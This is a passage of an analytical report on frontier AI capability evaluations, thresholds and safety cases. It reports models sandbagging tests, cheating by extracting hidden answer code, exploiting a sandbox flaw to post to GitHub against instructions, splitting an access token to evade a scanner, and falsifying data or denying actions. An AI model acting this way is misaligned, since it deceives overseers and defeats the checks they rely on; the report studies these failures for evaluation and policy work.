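| FrontierMath (research-level maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
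| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The two kinds of gain overlap, so they can't be added together. The gains from larger budgets varied a good deal between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only twelve problems. Still, an evaluator who stopped at the usual budget would have measured scores that were very slightly too low on some benchmarks and more than ten points too low on others, and could not have known which without testing larger budgets.

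The last column requires careful reading because McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of a model's answers was right, even if the model could not tell which one. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was correct, but only 9.3 when it did not. An attacker trying to enter a network usually finds out whether an attempt has worked, while someone following a model's advice on growing a virus may not find out for weeks. Evaluators should therefore use the threat model to decide how much feedback a test provides.

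In hacking tests, the larger budgets still did not reach a limit. On a set of 71 security puzzles, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens per attempt. McFadyen and colleagues express the remaining improvement as a slope at the end of the budget:

slope = [ score at full budget − score at half budget ] ÷ log₁₀ 2

This slope is the gain in percentage points for each tenfold increase in tokens, if the trend continues. A model that scores 60% with 25 million tokens and 63% with 50 million has a slope of about 10, so its 63% is far from an upper bound. A slope near zero is more reassuring, but it can also mean that the scaffold wastes the extra tokens.

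Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. A regulator that keeps the same budget from year to year may therefore underestimate each new generation by more than the last.

The choice of scaffold can matter just as much. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes with its own scaffold. Preliminary runs with Codex, the scaffold OpenAI had built for its product, gave an estimate of less than an hour. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) is a controlled comparison of three scaffolds on five models. It warns that comparing one model in its team's best scaffold with another model in a different scaffold confuses the quality of the scaffolds with that of the models.

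### A cautious "not yet"

A developer can make a useful safety case without an absolute upper bound on a model's capabilities. It can claim that the model remained well short of the dangerous level after serious elicitation, and that users and developers are unlikely to close the gap before the next test. Davidson and colleagues call this gap a safety buffer and propose starting protective measures below the level currently thought hazardous. Barnett and Thiergart also recommend red lines much more conservative than would be necessary if tests were reliable, although they doubt that anyone can be sure how wide the gap should be.

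METR argued this way in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which assessed whether OpenAI's models might, within six months, speed up AI researchers more than tenfold or survive on their own while evading shutdown. METR first estimated the model's time horizon, with an interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It then resampled its data many times and, for each sample, projected the past growth of OpenAI's models forward. It also allowed for OpenAI having had equally capable models internally for 60 days before release. At the 97.5th percentile of the projections, the horizon reached 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought that most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay below 20 hours, and that even 20 hours fell short of what either danger required.

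The conclusion did not depend on the details of the measurement. METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. Excluding seven faulty tasks raised the time horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes. When METR also counted successful cheating as legitimate, it rose to about 5 hours 15 minutes, which METR still considered far from concerning.

Part of the argument depended on OpenAI's assurances to METR that it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities and that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them.

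The forecast also shows how quickly a margin can disappear. The horizon of at least 16 hours that METR reported for Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 was above the worst case it had calculated for OpenAI's models for April. The comparison is loose, because the model came from a different company and METR had since expanded its task set. METR had also said that it could not rule out a break in the trend. But a regulator that had applied the November margin to the whole industry would have been too relaxed by spring. A finding that a capability is not yet present therefore needs an expiry date, and the developer has to test again before that date.

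### When the model holds back

All of this assumes that the model performs as well as it can. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes two cases of sandbagging. A model may hide a dangerous ability so that it isn't restricted, or it may underperform on work that matters for safety, such as a security review. The first case could directly undermine an argument that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability.

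Researchers can make models sandbag, or deliberately underperform, in experiments. *Propensities Please* (2026), a study of models that behave well only when they think someone is watching, tested a model on questions with and without a note. The note said that the questions were a proxy for dangerous capabilities and that high scores would count as a sign that the model could sabotage research. The model never sandbagged without the note. With it, the model sandbagged on 43% of questions, but often doubted the scenario and answered honestly. After further training on documents that made it believe the note, it sandbagged on 96%. The experiment shows that a stated consequence can change a model's score, but not how often models sandbag in ordinary evaluations.

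In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether evaluators could detect sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. A red team prepared five models and secretly trained two of them to do this on certain tests. A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to find the sandbagging models. The team could read the models' answers, try different prompts, examine the models' internal activity and compare the models with a weaker one that it knew to be honest.

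The blue team classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models of sandbagging, and was confident that the only model fit for release was one of the sandbagging models. Monitoring the models' internal activity gave better evidence than reading their answers, but it also raised false alarms, and the team did not trust it enough to rely on it.

In a second round, the blue team had 80 more person-hours and could train the models. It caught the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because it ran out of time. More usefully, training on a single correct demonstration of a test task restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. This training sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so a jump in the score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

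If a little training raises a model's score on a dangerous task, anyone able to fine-tune the model could get the same result, so the reason for the earlier low score matters less to a regulator. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on the kind of task used in the test. A developer that argues that its model is safe because the model lacks a dangerous capability should therefore have to report the score after that training.

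These results come from one blue team and ten artificial models, five of which were used in a practice game. Models that researchers have trained to underperform may be easier to restore to full performance than a model that developed this behavior on its own. The tests also had clear correct answers, which made demonstrations easy to supply.

An earlier paper, *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024), found that small random changes to a sandbagging model's parameters could improve its score, and called such improvement a reliable signal of sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues tried related methods after their contest and thought some were promising, but found no strong evidence that the blue team would have won with them.

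*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, a later paper by Ryd and colleagues, tests whether training still helps when the testers know less than the model. The researchers first trained a sandbagging model on a weaker model's answers, then rewarded it for answers that the weaker model judged good. The two steps together recovered 88% to 99% of full performance, according to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models*. Rewards alone almost always failed, because the model learned to satisfy the weaker judge without giving better answers.

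The method worked only if the model could not distinguish training from deployment. When the model could tell them apart and the supervisor was very weak, recovery fell from 88% to 36% on maths and from 99% to 60% on science questions. Evaluation awareness therefore affects capability tests as well as tests of conduct. The tasks were also short, and a model has many more opportunities to hold back during a long research project.

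Barnett and Thiergart also foresaw that testers, who can train a model on known types of software flaw, would have no examples of types that no human has discovered. Training on demonstrations therefore works well for revealing hidden abilities that people also have, but much less well for revealing superhuman ones.

### The measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating creates the opposite problem, because a model can pass without having done the work. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested using its standard scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

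The estimate of the model's horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these runs.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

Each way of scoring runs in which the model cheated has a flaw. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, which nobody knows. Counting it as success credits the model with nearly seven working weeks of ability, based partly on work it never did. Leaving out these runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

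METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. Its task set has so few very long tasks that a small number of disputed runs can change the estimate substantially. Seven months earlier, METR had found cheating in about 4% of the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max runs it checked, and counting those runs as successes had raised the model's estimated time horizon by only about an hour.

Nevertheless, METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was below OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, the top level in the company's framework, and would not enable fully automated AI research. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, which together suggested that the model was not far ahead of the best existing ones at software and research. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post.

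The judgement seems reasonable, but the evidence for it is weaker than in the November case, where every treatment of the data led to the same conclusion. In June, the horizon was inconclusive, so METR had to compare the model with others. That comparison is reassuring only if those models are themselves below the Critical level and GPT-5.6 Sol did not also cheat on the tests that OpenAI reported. The cheating is also evidence that the model has some skill at finding bugs, because it found exploitable ones in its test environment, and an evaluation of hacking ability should count that.

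METR has since added harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), its latest update, was published in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks take people far longer and some call for judgement. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Longer tasks should help set bounds on what strong models can do. But open-ended tasks are harder to use in elicitation, because testers cannot automatically check which attempts to reward.

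### What a report of a negative result should disclose

*Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a claim about a model's ability that omits the elicitation is really a claim about a testing configuration. To judge whether a failure reflects the model or the test, a reader needs to know:

1. **Which model the testers used.** The report should identify the exact version and say whether it still refused dangerous requests. A refusal is not evidence of inability.
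2. **How they tried to bring out its ability.** This covers the scaffold, tools, prompts, fine-tuning, number of attempts and feedback after each one, along with any alternatives that did worse.
3. **How the score changed with computing.** McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance across a range of budgets. A single score can conceal a curve that is still rising.
4. **Why the model failed.** Running out of tokens, refusing, meeting a faulty task and making a real mistake have different implications, so the report should count them separately.
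5. **How much cheating they found, and what they did with it.** Results under each treatment show whether the conclusion depends on the choice.
6. **What they did about sandbagging.** A statement that nobody saw any is worth little without the detector's error rate. METR disclosed that the monitor it used on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had caught 79% of artificial examples in an earlier test. The score after training on correct demonstrations is more informative.
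7. **What they took on trust.** The report should list each assurance from the developer that the testers did not verify, and say which conclusions would fail if it were false.
8. **How large the safety margin is and when it expires.** The reader should be able to see the distance to the dangerous level, the improvement that the testers allowed for, and the events that would require a new test, such as a better scaffold or the theft of the model's files.

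## Capability thresholds: turning a measurement into a trigger

The proposal's third premise is that developers or regulators can set thresholds in time and define them clearly enough to tell when a model has crossed one.

### The parts of a threshold

Heron, the invented model, crossed its hacking threshold by breaking into a simulated network in more than a quarter of its attempts. That rule combines several decisions that a real policy has to make separately. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for severe risks, makes most of them explicit for biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI starts from the harm, terrorism that kills or gravely injures thousands of people. It then names the ability that would make this much more likely: giving a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known weapon. OpenAI cannot test that ability directly, so it uses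 scores on question sets as a substitute. For each set it fixes an "indicative threshold" in advance, the score at which a model may have the ability. It runs the tests before every major release. If it decides that a model has the ability, it must guard the model's files more closely and have safeguards against misuse in place before release.

OpenAI measures how much more help a model gives than the tools available in 2021. If it instead compared each new model with the best one already on the market, each would add only a little, and models could become very dangerous without any of them crossing the threshold.

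METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers that are not yet at the frontier, distinguishes two scores. An early-warning threshold is a score low enough that the developer can be confident any model below it lacks the dangerous ability. A hazardous capability indicator is the developer's best estimate of what a model with the ability would score. A score between the two is inconclusive, so the developer needs to run harder tests. The template has the developer repeat the full evaluation for any model trained with at least four times the effective compute (computing power, adjusted for more efficient methods) of the last one evaluated. The developer also repeats it at least every six months, because better tools and fine-tuning can improve a model without a new training run.

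The weakest step is usually the inference from a test score to the ability it is meant to measure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from four tests for the biological threshold. Astra refused many of the questions, so OpenAI also calculated a score that counts refusals as successes.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Source of the threshold | Astra's score | Score counting refusals as successes |
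|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 31% | About the 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols, 108 questions | 54% | 80th percentile of 19 scientists | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge, 60 questions | 80% | Experts' most common answers | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols, 156 questions | 36.4% | 80th percentile of 12 scientists | 48.4% | 63.5% |

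OpenAI counted three of the four tests as above the threshold and, as a precaution, treated Astra as having the ability. The result of the third test depended entirely on how OpenAI counted refusals. The threshold for the fourth depends on the scores of the few best people in a group of twelve. All four tests compare the model with experts, although the ability in question is helping novices. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, models that did very well on such questions gave novices a benefit too uncertain to distinguish from none. OpenAI acknowledges that further laboratory studies might change its conclusion.

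### Thresholds based on risk, compute or revenue

A risk threshold is the highest probability of a given harm that a developer or a society will accept. Unlike a capability threshold, it takes into account how many people would misuse an ability and how well safeguards would stop them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, recommend that companies set a risk threshold first and use it to determine how strong safeguards must be at a given test score. Otherwise, they argue, a company decides how much risk is acceptable by choosing its safeguards, and outsiders cannot easily examine that decision.

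The probability is hard to estimate. Suppose that 20 people a year try to cause an epidemic and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. The yearly chance of an epidemic is then about 1 in 5,000. A model that doubled each person's chance would raise this to 1 in 2,500, exceeding a regulator's limit of, say, 1 in 3,000. But nobody knows how many people try or how often they would succeed. Even if both figures were certain, the interval from Hong and colleagues' trial, in which AI multiplied success by between 0.74 and 2.62, would put the yearly chance anywhere from about 1 in 6,800 to 1 in 1,900. Risk thresholds are therefore more useful for explaining why a capability threshold was set at a particular level than for deciding whether a particular model may be released.

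Legislators have mostly used something easier to measure. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations. California's law on frontier AI applies above 10²⁶ and puts heavier duties on developers with annual revenue of more than $500 million. A common approximation for training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

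where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the network) and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 300 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would need about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to come under the European presumption but not the Californian law.

A developer can calculate training compute before training begins, when no capability test is possible, and a model cannot lower it by sandbagging. But compute is an increasingly poor guide to what a model can do. OpenAI noted in 2025 that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training. The fine-tuning for tool use that Davidson and colleagues described also takes little compute. A developer that applied it to a model trained with 10²⁵ operations would stay well below California's threshold, yet on the tasks the fine-tuning improves, the model would perform as well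 as one trained with 2 × 10²⁶.

Revenue is an even more indirect measure of danger, but it indicates whether a company can afford to comply. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, METR's policy director, Painter (2025), described start-ups that reached the frontier with fewer than 30 employees. One person told him that meeting the security requirements might mean stopping all research and moving the whole team onto security. A revenue threshold would exempt such a company, but its model could be as dangerous as a large developer's. Compute and revenue are reasonable ways to decide who has to run tests, but using either in place of the tests would exempt some of the models that the proposal most needs to cover.

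### How early the alarm must sound

A developer needs time to build safeguards, so it has to start before a model reaches the dangerous level. Suppose that a regulator sets a threshold *T* of 40 hours on METR's time-horizon scale, or about a week of human work. Ability doubles every *d* months, the developer tests every *I* months, and the safeguards take *L* months to build. In the worst case, a test finds the developer's best model just below the alarm level *A*, and nobody acts. The developer discovers that it has passed the alarm at the next test, *I* months later, and finishes the safeguards *L* months after that. In the meantime the ability has doubled (*I* + *L*)/*d* times. The safeguards are ready only if *A* × 2^((*I* + *L*)/*d*) is no higher than *T*, so the highest safe alarm level is

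*A* = *T* / 2^((*I* + *L*)/*d*)

If ability doubles every four months, and testing and building the safeguards take three months each, ability doubles one and a half times in those six months. That is growth by a factor of 2.83, so the alarm has to be set at about 14 hours. The next table shows how the alarm level changes with the doubling time, and what happens if the safeguards take a year to build.

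| Doubling time | Alarm level if safeguards take 3 months | Alarm level if safeguards take 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 28 hours | 17 hours |
| 7 months | 22 hours | 9 hours |
| 4 months | 14 hours | 3 hours |
| 3 months | 10 hours | 1¼ hours |
| 2 months | 5 hours | 13 minutes |

A wrong guess about the doubling time can use up the whole margin. If the regulator assumed seven months and set the alarm at 22 hours, but the true doubling time was four months, a model that scored just under 22 hours would reach 40 hours in about three and a half months. By then the developer would have known for only two weeks that the model had passed the alarm level, and would need another two and a half months to finish the safeguards.

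Cutting a month from the testing interval helps exactly as much as cutting a month from the building time, because the formula uses only the sum of the two delays. With continuous testing and a four-month doubling time, the alarm could be set at 24 hours instead of 14. With the six-month interval in METR's template, it would have to be set at about 8 hours.

An early alarm can also be easier to measure than the threshold. Until METR added harder tasks, it considered measurements of time horizons above 16 hours unreliable, so it could have tested for a 14-hour alarm but not for a 40-hour threshold. A regulator should still check the upper end of the uncertainty interval against the alarm level. METR's usual estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, which would not have set off a 14-hour alarm, but the interval extended to 40 hours, which would have.

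The formula assumes steady growth. METR's estimates rose from 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview four months later. That comparison is loose, but it implies a doubling time of less than two months. At that rate, the alarm would have had to be set below three hours, roughly at the earlier model's estimate. METR's template guards against such jumps by requiring a safety case before each large increase in training, with a forecast that the next model will stay below every threshold for which the developer lacks safeguards.

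### The levels that companies have set

OpenAI's framework sets two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas. A High capability significantly increases an existing danger, and a Critical one creates a danger with no ready precedent. The framework defines the levels for each area as follows.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | The model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | It enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole engineering process for a regulated or new biological threat without human help |
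| Cybersecurity | It automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits flaws that matter in practice | It finds unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and writes working attacks without human help, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | It is worth as much as a capable mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher, compared with 2024 | It fully automates AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by several months of progress at five times the 2024 speed |

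A High rating requires stronger security in all three areas and, for weapons and hacking, safeguards against misuse before release. For a Critical rating, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This requirement depends on a standard that OpenAI had not yet written when it published the framework in April 2025.

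Anthropic similarly separates help with known chemical and biological weapons (its CB-1 threshold) from help with novel ones (CB-2). It has another threshold for AI that could automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Google DeepMind's thresholds, called critical capability levels, also cover weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. In September 2025 the company added a level for harmful manipulation, whereas OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework five months earlier.

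OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria: it could plausibly lead to severe harm, it can be measured, the harm would be on a severe enough scale, earlier tools could not have produced the same outcome, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Persuasion did not meet all five, and in OpenAI's view neither did a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, which Barnes's team had chosen as its first test in 2023. OpenAI still studies that ability but has set no threshold for it that triggers a duty. Requiring that a capability be measurable makes sense for a policy that depends on tests, but it excludes dangers that nobody can yet measure.

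### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI had to apply its highest level for the first time in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI was already tightening security when Astra's test results came in. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it "cannot rule out" a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

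The phrase puts the burden of proof on the developer. Without waiting for proof that Astra had crossed the threshold, OpenAI added isolated test environments, restrictions on network access and encryption for the model's files, and paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) for the latest models the company intended to deploy. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold until 28 August. The company gave the July break-in and Astra's results as reasons for slowing down.

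On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra Critical, based on both automated tests and expert assessments. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, even at the lowest effort tested. OpenAI suspected contamination, because in one task the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and succeeded by recalling a different published one. OpenAI then built a new version of the test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

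The most direct evidence came from long attempts on real software, in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but could not give it ideas. According to the system card, Astra took 29 hours to break out of a widely used browser's protections. The experts found that this copy lacked some of the usual defences, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, and it succeeded in another 12 hours. It also took full control of a well-defended operating system within 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security company, reported that Astra solved 86 of its 226 hardest real-world challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the top category.

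The definition calls for flaws of all severity levels in "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI described full successes against one browser and one operating system, and Irregular's results could support a finding that Astra fell just short of the threshold. OpenAI chose the stricter level despite this doubt, which seems right given the harm involved. But a company with more to lose from a delay could have cited the same definition and results to stay at High. An outsider could not have shown that such a company was wrong, because the system card includes cut-off scores for its biology tests but none for the hacking tests.

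OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after the designation and 27 days after the "cannot rule out" statement. In its 2025 framework, the company had expected to update the document before any model reached Critical, but the revision was still only planned on 18 August, and the September decision used the 2025 definition. OpenAI also halted development only in part, allowing work that met the new controls to continue. The partial halt complied with the framework if those controls met a Critical standard, but the framework does not define one.

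The threshold partly met the premise's test. OpenAI had written it down more than a year before it was needed, and it led to demanding precautions, including new monitoring that the company estimated used about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. Astra came about seven months after the first model that OpenAI treated as High for hacking, so the lower level did provide a warning. But the company still had to work out most of what Critical required after a model had reached that level.

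### Developers as authors of their own limits

A company that sets its own threshold can make it lenient, interpret it generously or change it. Under OpenAI's framework, test results inform the decision, but so does "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". An internal safety group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders can reject it, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI may also weaken its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival.

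An argument for that last clause is that, as Painter pointed out, one company's restraint may achieve little, and could even increase the risk, if dangerous models are already widely available. The original proposals allowed a company to continue in that situation, but only if it told the authorities that the danger had become intolerable and asked the state to intervene. OpenAI's version requires the company to be open about the adjustment, but not to call for intervention.

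Revisions can also remove information. OpenAI's first framework had four levels. The 2025 version dropped Low and Medium because they had played no part in the company's decisions. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* argues that the lower levels had helped outsiders follow how close a model was to danger. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the new version as clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together but not much of a commitment, since it mostly leaves open how much confidence in the safeguards is enough. Anthropic made a larger change by dropping its pledge to pause development if it lacks adequate safeguards. In August 2026, while OpenAI was holding back training, Anthropic said that its most capable models did not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its own report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

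The problem extends beyond these companies. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI graded the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria, which they based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They recorded a score for each company on each criterion, with supporting quotations and their reasoning. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the highest score on each criterion would have scored 54% overall.

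Stelling and colleagues graded companies' written commitments, so a company's score depends on how thorough its document is and may not reflect how careful the company is. The scoring also involved judgement, and the comparison is with industries that have had decades to develop their practices. Scores on the four parts of the assessment are more informative than the totals. In governance, which covers who decides and who checks, a company that combined the best practices of all the companies would score 75%, against a median of 20%, so most could improve a great deal by copying others. In risk analysis, which includes setting thresholds, the same combination would score only 39%. No company scored as high as 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" with no measurable condition.

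This suggests that regulators should begin by taking some decisions away from the companies. A law could specify the harms, the abilities and the baseline for comparison, and require a company to give reasons before it changes a threshold. It could also leave the final classification to someone else, as METR's template already does by giving that decision jointly to a committee and an outside organisation. The company, which has the most to gain from a lenient reading of a threshold, would then no longer be the only one interpreting it, though the thresholds themselves would be no more precise.

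### When the tests run out

Precise thresholds need tests that models can still fail, and these are becoming scarce. Painter gave the example of RE-Bench, METR's set of research tasks that take experts about eight hours. The tasks took months to create, and by early 2025 models were doing about as well as the experts did in their first two hours. He expected that, for almost every danger, it would become harder to argue that a model is incapable of causing it, and suggested that developers might have to base some thresholds on how people use models or on reports of incidents. Incidents are convincing evidence that a model has an ability, but a threshold based on them gives no warning before the first one happens.

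OpenAI's tests for Astra were at several stages of this process. The company had retired its earlier tests for High hacking ability because models passed them too easily, and it was considering retiring two of the four biology tests in the table above. For Critical biological ability, it had introduced three new tests, such as predicting how small changes to a human protein affect its function. OpenAI said the cut-offs for these tests were difficult to set, and it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra did not reach any of the three cut-offs, which gives some reassurance that it could not do these tasks, but the link between the cut-offs and an expert's ability to build a new weapon is a matter of opinion.

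There was even less evidence on self-improvement. Astra solved 78% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research, which the company reported as below its cut-off for High. If that means 32 of 41, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 63% to 88%, so the test alone could not show that Astra was below a cut-off under 88%. OpenAI also tested Astra on tasks such as speeding up the training of a small model, but noted that success on these did not demonstrate an ability to run training at the frontier. Other companies are also short of evidence. Anthropic, for example, has relied partly on a survey of 16 of its staff to judge its models' research ability.

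Judgement of this kind can still be useful if those exercising it give reasons that others can challenge. The harder problem is that OpenAI has no level above Critical. Once Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity, a successor could be far better at hacking without crossing another threshold. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a different arrangement, in which every model must pass one safety review before it moves from closed research to employee use and another before public release. By then, OpenAI had held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. For models this capable, the release decision depends on evidence about their behaviour and how well their safeguards work.

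## Alignment evaluations required once a threshold is crossed

The fourth premise is that when an inability argument no longer works for a model, its developer can still show that the model is safe, using evidence about how it behaves and how well its safeguards work.

### The conditional rule

In the if-then commitments that Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes, a developer delays deployment or development if the required protections are not ready. Applied to one harm at a time, such a commitment becomes a rule with four steps:

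1. The developer takes the upper end of its estimate of the model's ability, after serious elicitation, and adds the improvement it expects before the next test. If the result is below the threshold, the inability argument suffices until that test is due.
2. If the result reaches the threshold and people could cause the harm by misusing the model, the developer must show that safeguards would stop them. Evidence of alignment is not enough here.
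3. If the result reaches the threshold and the model could cause the harm on its own initiative, the developer must show that it does not tend to try, that monitoring and containment would stop it, or enough of both.
4. A developer that cannot show this holds the model back.

A small formula makes "enough of both" more definite. If *a* is the share of uses in which the model attempts the harm, and *s* is the share of attempts that safeguards stop, then

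rate of harm = *a* × (1 − *s*)

Suppose a regulator accepts one harmful success in a million uses. If safeguards stop 99% of attempts, the model can attempt the harm once in 10,000 uses without exceeding that limit. Without safeguards, it can attempt the harm only once in a million uses. This calculation assumes that safeguards work equally well against every attempt, so it would allow too many attempts by a model that waited until nobody was monitoring it.

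Alexa Pan of Redwood Research describes the ideal argument for low risk as showing that a model lacks means, motive and opportunity. Capability tests address means, alignment evidence addresses motive, and safeguards address opportunity. The conditional rule starts with capability tests because means are the easiest of the three to test.

In its June 2026 work on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR also concentrated on capability, because it considered capability a more important limit on catastrophic loss of control than alignment for current models. It expected alignment to matter more as models improved.

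According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of part of Anthropic's documentation, Claude Mythos Preview was the best-aligned model Anthropic had released and also posed the greatest alignment-related risk. A more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves, its methods are harder for people to follow, and people have more reason to leave it unsupervised. If a new model misbehaves half as often as its predecessor but does ten times as much damage each time, the expected damage is five times as great.

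### The case for testing alignment from the start

Waiting for a threshold before evaluating alignment can mean missing chances to correct problems during training. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes alignment audits at several points during fine-tuning. If an audit revealed a warning sign, the company would look for the cause, return to an earlier version of the model and retrain it differently. Anthropic had already done something similar with Claude 3.7. It tested partly trained versions, found that the model was exploiting flaws in how programming tasks were marked, and partly solved the problem by changing the fine-tuning.

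Models also act inside a company before it decides whether to release them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one internal test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, the isolated environment it was running in, and then posted to GitHub. In another task, a scanner detected an access token and blocked the model. The model split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled it when needed. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured such behaviour, and the company paused access to the model.

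Capability tests also depend partly on alignment, since a model that is sandbagging can make an inability argument look sound.

These are good reasons to test alignment early, but not to make every developer prove it that early. A regulator could require developers to run alignment tests from the first stages of training and report the results, and require them to show safety only for models above a threshold. The developer and the regulator would then learn about a weak model's faults while they were still easy to study and fix, without those faults blocking its release.

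### Five kinds of alignment evidence

In a behavioural scenario, evaluators put a model in a situation where misbehaviour would help it finish a task, and record what it does. This provides better evidence than a questionnaire that asks the model what it would do in a dilemma, because its answers may not match what it does with real tools. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes fixed sets of such tests, which check, for example, whether agents get around an explicit denial of permission, conceal obstacles that kept them from finishing, or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. Fixed tests are good for comparing models and detecting when a known fault has returned, but they cover only faults that someone has thought to test for.

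Apollo Research tests models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing misaligned goals, and summarises the results in *A Science of Scheming*. In November 2025, it found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max sometimes falsified data, pretended to have finished tasks and denied its earlier actions. Apollo still made an inability argument, judging the model unlikely to be capable of causing a catastrophe through scheming. By July 2026, its main conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol was that it had found no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the other models it tested. As with METR's comparison of the same model's capabilities, the reassurance depends on how safe the other models are.

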